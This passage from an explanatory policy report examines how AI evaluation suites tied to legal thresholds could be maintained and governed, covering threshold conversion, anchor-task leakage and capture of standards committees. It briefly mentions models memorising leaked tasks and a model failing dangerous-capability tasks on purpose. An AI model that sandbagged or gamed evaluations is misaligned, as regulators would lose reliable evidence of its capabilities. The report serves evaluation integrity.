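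SPEC gives users more time to adjust. Its policy document (SPEC, 2024) requires a written plan, approval by a steering committee and a public notice before SPEC retires a suite. SPEC then keeps accepting results for three to twelve months, with six recommended, because its customers plan around the tests. It may also require anyone who submits a result on the old suite to submit one on the new suite. It did this in 2026 with the 2017 CPU suite, which it retired on 17 November. People can still use the old suite privately, but anyone who publishes a new score must say that SPEC has retired the suite.

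### Keeping scores comparable

Scores from two versions of a suite can be compared only if something stays the same in both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that people who design school exams usually rely on either common questions or common test-takers. SPEC's paired results use common test-takers, because the same machine runs both suites. *Anchor tasks*, which a maintainer keeps in the suite while changing the others, are common questions.

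Item response theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, turns this overlap into a conversion. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that an AI model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty on the same scale. The function exp raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. P rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units higher.

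Suppose every task in the old suite has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 60% has an ability of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If every task in the new suite is 0.8 units harder, the model's ability is about 0.4 units below the tasks' difficulty, so it scores 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or about 40%. A legal threshold of 60% on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 40% on the new one. If the regulator left it at 60%, the duty would apply only to models that would have scored at least about 77% on the old suite.

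This assumes that every task in a suite is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the old tasks are two units easier than average and half are two units harder, and that each new task is again 0.8 units harder than the one it replaces. The 60% threshold then becomes 51%. A maintainer should therefore calculate P for each task and average the values, which requires test results from models of very different abilities. As *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, a task's failure rate means little unless you know how capable the models that failed it were.

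Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks, adding a slope for how widely each benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. They used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects a score, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the scores unchanged. They therefore fixed the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to zero. Anchor tasks likewise fix the scale when a suite changes.

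### What happens if the anchors leak

Suppose the anchors are as hard as the old suite was on average, and a model solves 60% of the anchors and 40% of the new tasks. By the formula, the model's ability is about 0.4 units above the difficulty of the anchors and 0.4 units below that of the new tasks, so the new tasks are about 0.8 units harder. In practice, a maintainer would average this estimate over many models.

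But anchors stay in use for longer than other tasks, which gives them more time to leak. If the model has memorised some of them and solves 70%, the sum comes out differently:

| | Anchors solved | New tasks solved | Estimated extra difficulty | 60% threshold becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean anchors | 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Leaked anchors | 70% | 40% | 1.25 | 30% |

The new tasks haven't changed, but the leak makes them look harder, so the threshold drops too far. A model that would have scored only 49% on the old suite now reaches the threshold. Its developer could reasonably object, unless that developer had trained the model on the anchors.

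A maintainer can catch some leaks by looking at each anchor separately. If 19 anchors keep their relative difficulty and one becomes much easier, that one has probably leaked. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses three rounds of filtering to find tasks that give odd results for one family of models. The filtering is meant to pick a fair subset for scoring, but it could also flag anchors that only one developer has seen. If all the anchors have leaked to every developer, though, they all become easier together, and the results look the same as if the new tasks were harder. A maintainer could tell these two cases apart only with anchors that have stayed secret.

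Some error remains even with clean anchors. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. This error lowers the converted threshold, as a leak does, right after a replacement, when the regulator most needs the conversion.

A single number for ability also ignores specialisation. In the same study, the formula overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimated that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A conversion that is right on average could still favour one company over another.

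The formula used to estimate ability also matters. *Position*, the paper that measured how unstable leaderboard rankings are, notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different tasks. This happens in versions of item response theory that weight some tasks more than others. In the one-parameter version, models that take the same tasks and solve the same number of them get the same estimate, which would be much easier to defend in court.

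### Expiry dates, statistical triggers and votes

A fixed expiry date means nobody has to argue that a task is bad. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, an exam-like platform that would replace a fixed fraction of its questions every round. It could publish the retired questions, but they would no longer count toward new scores. If a suite ran two rounds a year and replaced the oldest 20% of its tasks each time, every task would last two and a half years. Each version would share 80% of its tasks with the one before, which leaves plenty to anchor comparisons between them. The drawbacks are that good tasks are retired along with bad ones, a faulty task stays until its expiry date, and somebody has to keep writing replacements.

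A statistical trigger retires tasks based on how models perform on them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a test item only if at least one model in a reference group solves it between 20% and 80% of the time. The rule is consistent, but someone still has to pick the reference group, and choosing stronger models would remove more of the easy items. Triggers also can't distinguish a hard task from a broken one. A rule that retires tasks once most models solve them would never remove a task whose tests reject every answer, while the 20% floor would remove it along with sound tasks that are still too hard.

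The same kind of rule can detect unannounced changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that Artificial Analysis has changed one of its tests if more than half of the models' scores move between two snapshots and the median change is at least one percentage point. A regulator could run that check on any suite it relies on.

Deciding whether a task is obsolete or its assumptions no longer hold takes judgement, so a vote makes more sense in those cases. But the voters may know which models would cross a threshold if the task were retired, and committees are slow. If the law names a particular version of an evaluation, everyone can be stuck with it for years, as has happened with official vehicle tests.

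For a suite with a legal threshold, tasks should probably expire by default on a set date unless the decision body votes to renew them, with a statistical trigger that can bring the review forward. Both developers and maintainers have reasons to keep a stale task. Under this default they would have to win a vote to keep it, whereas if retiring a task required a vote, they could keep it by stalling.

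### Why a saturated task may be worth keeping

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can plan a certain dangerous laboratory procedure, and the suite has tasks at that level of difficulty. Leading models now solve 95% of them. Someone ranking those models has good reason to drop the tasks. But for the regulator, the 95% score is a warning that models may be able to plan the procedure. If it retires the tasks, it will have trouble checking the next model, which may come from a smaller company or be free for anyone to download.

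In the one-parameter model, the information a task provides about a model's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving the task. It is highest when P is 50%. A new model whose ability is exactly at the danger level has a 50% chance of solving each of the old tasks, so each one provides 0.25 units of information. If the decision body has replaced them with tasks three units harder, to suit the leading models, P is about 5% and each task provides only 0.045. The regulator would then need between five and six times as many tasks to measure the new model equally well. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found a related weakness in two older benchmarks, BoolQ and HellaSwag, which do little to tell models apart because their questions cluster around one level of difficulty.

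A decision body could retire a task from the public ranking but keep it in a separate set for the threshold. The task still has to be sound. If it has leaked, a pass is weaker evidence of skill because the model may only be remembering the answer. A failure still probably means the model lacks the skill, unless it failed on purpose. A pass also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since a real attack involves much more than a written plan. The regulator will also need harder tasks for the leading models, which pass everything in the old set.

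## How standards bodies reach consensus

A body that votes on tasks needs a rule for how much agreement is enough. Standards bodies have a lot of experience with this because their members are often competitors who have to agree on one way to make or test something. Most standards bodies aim for *consensus*.

The usual definition of consensus comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2004. Consensus is "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake. The process must also try to take every side's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't have to end in unanimity.

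Under the current rules for ISO and IEC technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026), an objection counts as *sustained opposition* if an important part of the affected interests maintains it in minuted meetings and it is incompatible with what the committee otherwise agrees on. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are affected. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, they can record it and proceed.

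The definition leaves a lot to the chair's judgment. Suppose a biosecurity institute is the only one of 30 participants that objects to dropping laboratory tasks from an AI evaluation suite. The definition would allow a chair to treat the institute either as a lone dissenter or as the representative of everyone who worries about biological weapons.

### ISO and IEC count countries

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. The countries that take an active part in a committee are its participating members. A new standard goes through up to five steps:

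1. The committee votes on the proposal for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and four or five of them must name experts to do the work.
2. A working group writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft for at least eight weeks, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. If that is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle it. The chair can also skip this step.
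4. All national bodies vote for 12 weeks, in what ISO and IEC call the enquiry.
5. If the draft needs technical changes after the enquiry, there is usually a final vote of six weeks.

These rules are new. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single rulebook for both organisations would take effect on 5 October 2026.

A draft passes the enquiry or the final vote if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

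Suppose 28 participating members vote, 20 in favour and eight against. Approval is 71%, above the two-thirds required, but the draft fails because opposition is 29%, above the quarter allowed. When only participating members vote, the two-thirds condition never matters, because the other condition already requires 75% approval. If four countries from outside the committee also voted in favour, opposition would fall to eight out of 32, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass.

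The rule lets a minority block a draft if opponents number more than a third of supporters, so seven are enough to stop 20. The opponents don't have to share an objection or offer an alternative. ISO/IEC state that the idea of sustained opposition doesn't apply to these ballots, so nobody judges the merit of the objections beyond checking that they are technical. In the example, the draft would pass 21 to 7 if one of the eight opponents switched sides, and a country in that position can ask for a lot in return for its vote.

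Letting a quarter of countries block a standard is reasonable for most products. A standard that so many countries reject won't do much for world trade, and manufacturers can carry on as before while the committee tries again. But when an evaluation suite triggers legal duties, blocking a change keeps the current tasks in force, which may be what the minority wants.

### ANSI makes committees answer objections

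The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other organisations to write standards and checks how they do it. Each standard needs a committee, called a consensus body. ANSI (2025) requires the process to be open to anyone with a direct and material interest, and has rules to stop one interest from dominating it. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that these requirements remain in effect unchanged.

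An accredited organisation can propose its own test for consensus. In ANSI's example, a majority of the committee must vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting for or against must approve. A vote of 20 to 8 passes that test.

The duty to answer objections probably matters more than the percentage. The organisation must try to resolve every relevant objection from the public or from committee members who voted against the draft, and tell each objector in writing what it did and why. It then reports the unresolved objections and any substantive changes to the whole committee, whose members can change their votes. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which covers laser-safety standards, also lets members who missed the first ballot vote in this second round. If an objection persuaded two of the 20 supporters to switch, approval would fall to 18/28, or 64%, and the draft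 would fail. This second chance to persuade members helps an objector with a good argument more than one who just wants delay.

### The IETF avoids counting

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so a company could win any vote by telling its employees to sign up. Working groups look for *rough consensus* instead of voting. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014), an informational document, explains that the group has to address every technical objection but doesn't have to accommodate them all. A chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal, mainly to find out whether there are disagreements to discuss.

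Resnick argues that 100 people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has addressed. There might be rough consensus even with five in favour and 100 against, if the group has already dealt with every objection the 100 raise. This protects the group from being overruled by numbers alone, but it depends heavily on a chair who understands the subject and doesn't favour one side. Participants who think the chair got it wrong can appeal.

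### CEN and CENELEC weight the votes

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, also vote by country. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* describes how the convenor of a working group first judges whether its experts agree, and CEN later counts national votes. Under CEN-CENELEC (2026), a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes, from countries with at least 65% of the combined population of all those voting, while a CENELEC standard needs a simple majority of the votes and 71% of the weighted votes. Older descriptions can mislead, such as Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*, which gives 71% of the weighted votes as the test for CEN too.

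When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes of all members, then separately count those of "Blue-type" members, broadly the national bodies of the EU and the European Economic Area. The standard passes if the Blue-type members approve it. If they don't but the full membership does, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* gives the technical committee two weeks to discuss the matter before it goes to a higher board, where Blue-type members have the final say if there is still no agreement.

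Because votes are weighted by population, it matters a lot which countries object. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so in the Blue-type count those three could block a CEN draft that every other country supports, while Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg could not. Once a standard passes with the full membership, every member has to implement it, including those that voted against it.

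### One dispute under four procedures

Suppose 28 countries or committee members consider the earlier proposal to drop 20 of a suite's 40 laboratory tasks, which would raise one model's score from 58% to 62.5%, above the legal threshold. Twenty want to drop the tasks and eight want to keep them.

| Procedure | Result of 20 to 8 | Who could block the change | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Fails, so the tasks stay | Any eight of the 28 countries | 4 to 18 months |
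| ANSI-accredited body | Passes, unless two supporters switch | Any ten of the 28 members | 4 to 8 months |
| IETF | Depends on the objections | One person with a sound objection that nobody has answered | 6 to 8 months after the working group agrees |
| CEN, at the Commission's request | Passes if the 20 countries have 65% of the population | Countries with over 35% of the population, or any 13 countries | 6 to 12 months |

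The times are estimates. The shorter ISO/IEC estimate assumes that the committee treats the change as an amendment, skips the comment stage and needs no technical changes after the enquiry. The longer one assumes that everyone takes the full time the rules allow but each draft passes on the first attempt. The ANSI and CEN estimates include time for public comments, voting and replies.

The eight opponents have a decent argument, because a regulator can still use saturated tasks to check whether later models have reached the danger level. An ANSI committee would have to answer their objection in writing, and an IETF chair couldn't declare rough consensus until the group had addressed it. The group might well keep the tasks only for checking that level. ISO members could reach the same compromise while drafting, but in the final vote they can only accept the text, reject it or abstain.

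The consequences of a failed vote also matter. Suppose tasks expire by default, and 20 countries want to renew the laboratory tasks while eight don't. Under the ISO rule, the tasks would expire even though 71% of voters wanted to keep them. A minority allied with developers could therefore remove a suite's most worrying tasks by voting no. If tasks expire by default, renewal should probably need only a simple majority.

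### How long standards take

ISO and IEC now cancel any project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a draft method doesn't count towards the limit. For a new standard that goes through every step, the ballots and the comment period take at least 34 weeks, even with the shorter vote on the proposal, not including the time needed to write the draft and answer comments.

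The IETF isn't faster, even though its participants don't hold formal ballots. Christian Huitema's RFC 8963 (2021) examined a random sample of IETF and related documents approved in 2018. The average document took three years and four months from first draft to publication. The working group accounted for two years and ten months of that, or 85%. Wider review and approval took three or four months, as did editing and publication.

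When a law depends on this kind of process, late standards can put the law's timetable in doubt, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on the Act's high-risk rules before the Act became law, but the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, aiming for the end of 2026, they decided to let a small group of experts finish six late drafts and to let standards go straight to publication after a successful enquiry. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, describes the drafting as ongoing and behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

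Skipping the final vote saves a few months at most, which doesn't help much if the draft is a year late. Huitema's figures also suggest that getting experts to agree on a text, before any formal decision, takes most of the time. If so, giving the experts less to agree on would save more time than changing the voting rule.

### Whether consensus suits measurement

The best argument for consensus is that it brings out objections before a test counts. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model could lose points for not using a function name that the task never stated. Its developer would have objected quickly, and ANSI's rules would have required a reply. Consensus also makes results easier to accept, because a company whose objections were answered in writing has less reason to complain when its model crosses a threshold.

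Voting is a poor way to check whether a task's answer key is right, because that isn't a matter of opinion. Some lone reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam knew of something the others had missed, and a vote would have overruled them. The IETF's approach works much better here, because one person with the right paper is enough to stop the group. Voting makes more sense for questions with no correct answer, such as how much laboratory work should count compared with coding.

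Another problem is that a committee can settle on tasks that few members oppose. This could happen if only AI developers voted, each purely in its own interest, and the ISO rule applied to every task separately. If the suite triggered legal duties, developers would oppose the tasks their own models solve, so a task would get in only if at most a quarter of the models solved it. If the suite fed a public ranking, developers would oppose the tasks their models fail, so a task would get in only if at least three-quarters of the models solved it. In both cases the committee would reject the tasks that half of the models solve, which are the best for telling the models apart.

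Real committees do better than this because developers don't always know how their models will perform, and they can trade votes or care about having a good test. The mix of voters also matters a lot. If developers had only a third of the votes and everyone else approved of a task, more than three-quarters of the developers would have to oppose it to block it. A milder version of the problem can still occur in a careful committee. For example, SPEC's rule against chip-specific code kept out two popular AI programs.

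Speed is another problem. The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied each released about one model a month in 2025. At that rate, they would release more than 400 models during a 36-month ISO project. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so by the time a committee had answered comments and approved a list of tasks, those tasks could easily have stopped being useful.

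A government that needs a test sooner can use its own agencies. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a benchmarking process to assess AI models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), the order provides for consultation with NIST and other agencies. An agency process could be much quicker than a consensus standard, but outsiders have less say unless the agencies choose to ask them.

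### Fast-track documents

Because full standards are slow to produce, standards bodies also offer several lighter documents. An ISO or IEC committee can publish a *Technical Specification* on a subject that is still developing. This requires an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority, with no separate limit on votes against, so a vote of 20 to 8 would pass. For an urgent need, the committee can publish a *Publicly Available Specification* with a simple majority. It lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse. CEN and CENELEC have *workshop agreements*, which a temporary group open to anyone can produce quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC Guide 29* (2024) allows these agreements to contain computer code as well as text, so one could include the scoring programs for a set of tasks.

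The drawback is weaker agreement. ISO and IEC allow competing Publicly Available Specifications on the same subject, which works for a new technology but causes problems for a legal threshold. If two official suites existed and a model scored 58% on one and 63% on the other, its developer would prefer the first.

ISO and IEC can also adopt a document that another organisation has already published. The committee holds a four-week vote on whether to start, and the document then goes to the normal 12-week enquiry. An existing AI suite could become an international standard this way in about five months. However, the whole process has to start again each time the original organisation proposes a revision. A suite with two new versions a year would be in ballots for 32 weeks of every year.

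### Delegating the task list

A more promising answer is for the full committee to set the rules by consensus and for a smaller group to admit and retire individual tasks under them. The committee would agree on which capabilities the suite covers, how much each one counts, what evidence a new task needs, when a task should be retired, and how to convert a threshold between versions.

ISO and IEC already have two arrangements along these lines. One is the *standard as a database*, for collections of similar items such as graphical symbols. Anyone entitled to propose a standard can request a change to an item. Adding an item counts as routine maintenance, so it doesn't need a new project. With the default periods, a change takes up to 28 weeks: four to prepare, eight for comments, four for revisions, six for a vote, and six to report the result and publish. In that time, the developers that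 Baack and colleagues studied would release about 75 models at their 2025 rate. The vote uses the same two conditions as any other ISO standard, so a little over a quarter of the voters can still block a change. Purely editorial corrections can skip the vote, but repairing a faulty scoring rule would change how the task works and presumably wouldn't qualify.

The other arrangement is the *maintenance agency*, which a committee can request for a standard that needs frequent changes. ISO's or IEC's technical management board appoints the agency's members, approves its procedures, and must specifically authorise it to update the standard. This looks like a better fit for AI tasks because an agency could retire a broken task in days, although that depends on how much authority the board will grant.

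In the dispute over the laboratory tasks, the committee could have fixed coding and laboratory work at half the score each. The smaller group could then have dropped 20 typical laboratory tasks without changing the model's score of 55%. Nobody would have had to wait for a ballot, and the eight opponents would have had less reason to object.

But the group could still move a score by choosing atypical tasks. One safeguard would be to run a fixed set of models on the old and new lists, and require a vote of the full committee if any model's score changed by more than two percentage points. That would have triggered a vote in the earlier case in which removing four failed tasks raised a score from 58% to 60.4%. The new list should be compared with the last one the full committee approved, because otherwise the group could move a score by five points in three small steps.

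Delegating task selection also gives companies another way to influence an evaluation. A company that can't get the method it wants may try to get its people onto the group that picks the tasks, where there are fewer seats to win and fewer outsiders paying attention.

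## How companies come to dominate a committee, and what limits them

ANSI's rules for American standards forbid *dominance*, meaning authority, leadership or influence strong enough to shut out fair consideration of other viewpoints. A company doesn't need a majority to dominate a committee. It can recruit voters, hold the chair, pay for the work, employ most of the experts, or control access to the models the committee has to test. The best-documented cases come from other industries, and two of them reached the US Supreme Court.

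### Filling the room

In 1980, US steel companies won a vote on electrical safety by signing up new voters. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. Carlon, which made plastic conduit, asked the NFPA to allow that too. An NFPA panel approved the proposal, so it needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

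Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. Allied paid the membership dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied's lawyer said that these people included executives, sales agents and a sales director's wife, and that the steel companies had 230 votes between them. Carlon lost the vote by 394 to 390.

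The NFPA had about 31,500 members, so only 2.5% of them voted. The steel companies' 230 voters were less than 1% of the membership but cast 29% of the votes. Without Allied's 155, Carlon would have won by 390 to 239. A company can pack a meeting cheaply when most members don't attend, and few people are likely to turn up for a vote on 20 laboratory tasks.

Carlon's appeals within the NFPA failed, and it sued Allied under antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's process and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that antitrust law exempts attempts to influence legislation, but an appeals court disagreed. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Carlon, holding that this exemption did not protect Allied and that following the letter of the NFPA's rules did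 not make its conduct lawful.

The NFPA now makes people wait longer before they can vote. They must have been members for at least 180 days (Hoey, 2021, *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*). NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026) lists 25 December 2025 as the deadline to join for the vote on 25 June 2026. It isn't clear that the lawsuit prompted the change. A six-month wait would stop a last-minute recruiting drive, but a company that plans ahead could still recruit voters in time.

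The ruling would help a developer whose rivals had packed a private committee that chooses AI evaluation tasks. It would help less if a government agency chose the tasks, because the same opinion gives companies immunity for lobbying a government when the harm comes from the government's own decision. It might not help the public much either. If every developer wanted a suite that kept its models below a legal threshold, there might be no injured competitor with a reason to sue.

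### Recruiting countries

Companies can also pack committees in which countries vote. In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International submitted Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, to the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC. It used a fast-track procedure for finished texts. Approval required the usual ISO thresholds of at least two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against.

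| Vote | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 53% | 26% | Failed |
| March 2008 | 75% | 14% | Passed |

The 2007 figures come from Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), which reprints the official announcement, and the later ones come from ISO (2008). Between the two votes, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with 3,500 comments, which the organisers had merged into just over 1,000 issues, or about 200 a day. The delegates discussed the issues that countries considered most important and settled the rest by voting. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for the standard to pass, which ISO credits to the revisions.

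Critics also attributed the outcome to recruitment. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that more than 20 companies, many with strong links to Microsoft, joined Sweden's standards body in the days before it voted to support the format. Microsoft had also offered "market assistance" to companies that would vote in favour. Microsoft replied in *Open XML* that one employee had sent that offer to two partners, against company policy, and had withdrawn it within hours. It said that IBM was recruiting opponents, that Google had also joined late, and that the rules allowed all of this.

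The Swedish body annulled its vote and took no position. Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid* reported that the official reason was that one participant had voted twice, not that new members had joined. Microsoft therefore seems to have been right about the rules, but this is better evidence that the rules were weak than that the vote was fair.

The recruits also disrupted other work after they had voted. According to BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007), eleven countries became participating members before the September vote, and nearly all of them then ignored ballots on other subjects. Martin Bryan, who led a working group on document formats, complained in *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting* (2007) that the newcomers had made several important ballots fail. A ballot there didn't count unless at least half of the participating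 members voted.

One of those ballots, on a correction to an existing standard, closed in October 2007. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 872* (2007) lists eight countries in favour, none against and six abstaining. The correction failed because the other 24 of the 38 members didn't respond. If the eleven newcomers were all among the 38, only 12 of the 27 older members (44%) took part, so this ballot would have failed without the newcomers too.

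The same list shows that countries with equal votes can participate very unequally. None of the four African members responded, and neither did Brazil, India or China. Of the eight countries that took a position, seven were in Europe or North America, and the other was Japan. If an international AI committee gave every country a vote, much of the work could still fall to the few that can pay specialists to read the drafts.

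Four countries appealed against the approval of Office Open XML and lost (NISO, *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML*, 2008). The joint committee later revised its procedures, and Linux Today's *Lessons learned from a hasty standard* presents the revision as a reaction to the criticism.

### Chairing and drafting

One well-placed official can do as much as 155 voters. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) dominated the US market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In early 1971, Hydrolevel, a smaller company whose device had a short time delay, won over an important M&M customer. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the boiler code that most states have adopted. John James, an M&M vice president, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

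As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. M&M sent the letter under another executive's name, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who wrote the reply. Because he treated the reply as unofficial, he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and M&M's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

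Hydrolevel demanded a correction, and in June 1972 ASME wrote that the code didn't prohibit time delays. But in the same letter ASME confirmed the intent of its first one, and customers stayed wary. ASME investigated in 1974 after a newspaper article, didn't discover that James had helped write the question, and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. His part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

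The Court held ASME liable because Hardin and James had appeared to act with its authority, even if they meant only to help M&M. The Court reasoned that a standards body is in the best position to prevent abuse of its reputation. Since then, American standards bodies have had a financial reason to watch their volunteers.

An AI evaluation suite would constantly need similar rulings. A developer might ask whether its model may use a certain software tool, or whether an unexpected solution deserves credit. If a rival's employee answers alone, they can change a score without any vote on the task. Two people with no stake in the result should sign each ruling, and the maintainer should publish it with the question and the name of whoever asked.

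A later dispute involved both a sympathetic chairman and a packed committee. The 802.20 group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was working on a mobile broadband standard, and its members voted as individuals. IT World Canada reported an Intel engineer's complaint that at least 20 consultants were voting as a block for the chip company Qualcomm. The group's chairman later disclosed that he was also a Qualcomm consultant. Mills (2006) warned the group in *Update on IEEE 802.20* that members had not fully disclosed their affiliations and that it had "become dominated". The IEEE suspended the group in June 2006.

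In September the IEEE replaced all the group's officers and dissolved its balloting groups. It also required everyone to state at each meeting who had directly or indirectly paid for or requested their participation, according to Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward*. In July 2007 the IEEE said that concerns about dominance had continued, and it gave each organisation a single vote. The group then sent its draft to the next ballot with no votes against. The new chairman, or the several companies whose contributions had broadened the draft, may deserve some of the credit. Still, the order of events suggests that disclosure alone didn't solve the problem, because it left each paid consultant with a vote.

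### Paying for the work

Good tasks cost money, and whoever maintains a suite rarely earns back what it is worth to everyone else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models this by giving a private maintainer only a fraction of a valid benchmark's benefit to society. If that benefit grows with the square root of spending, a maintainer that captures half of the benefit will spend only a quarter of the ideal amount. AI companies want the tests and have the money to fill that gap.

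FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had supported the project. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about this support.

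Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and that it should have insisted on more openness. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from more computing power, a different set of problems or a better set-up. Different model versions could also explain the gap, so it isn't evidence of cheating.

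Epoch now describes the arrangement publicly, and it held back 20 of the 50 problems in a later, harder set. Holding problems back is useful, but a small held-back set can reveal only large differences. Suppose a model solves around 30% of 300 problems, and its developer has the solutions to 250 of them. The standard error of the difference between its scores on the two groups is √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/250 + 1/50)), or about 7 percentage points. A gap of up to about 14 points could easily be chance, and a much smaller benefit from having the solutions can move a model across a threshold.

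The main fault was that the maintainer let its funder own the tasks, see the answers and control when the public found out. Other developers had none of these advantages. A company can pay for a suite without getting any of them if the contract rules them out before anyone writes a task.

### Supplying the only experts

A committee can refuse a company's money and still depend on its staff. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that as models improve, only the hardest tasks still separate them, and few people can write such tasks. It also assumes that the cost of writing a task rises faster as the task gets harder. Part of its evidence is data on more than 1,000 professionals from a platform that recruits specialists to evaluate AI.

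AI companies compete to hire the same experts that a committee needs. Suppose a committee looks for people to review virus-engineering tasks and finds 12 who are qualified, nine of whom do paid work for developers. If it barred those nine, the remaining three would have to check every task and could easily miss a mistake, but admitting all nine would give the companies three-quarters of the places. The committee would do better to let all 12 report errors but give a say in the decision only to the three who don't work for developers. It could also pay to train more independent reviewers, though that would take years.

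### Controlling access to models

A committee needs models, preferably unreleased ones, to test a task before admitting it. Developers decide who gets early access to their models and to which version. They could make a maintainer wait longer for access if it publishes results that embarrass them, and a maintainer that wants early access has a reason to offer them something in return.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, ranks the models by these votes and lets developers test unreleased models privately on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4%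 of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Training on such data raised a model's results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

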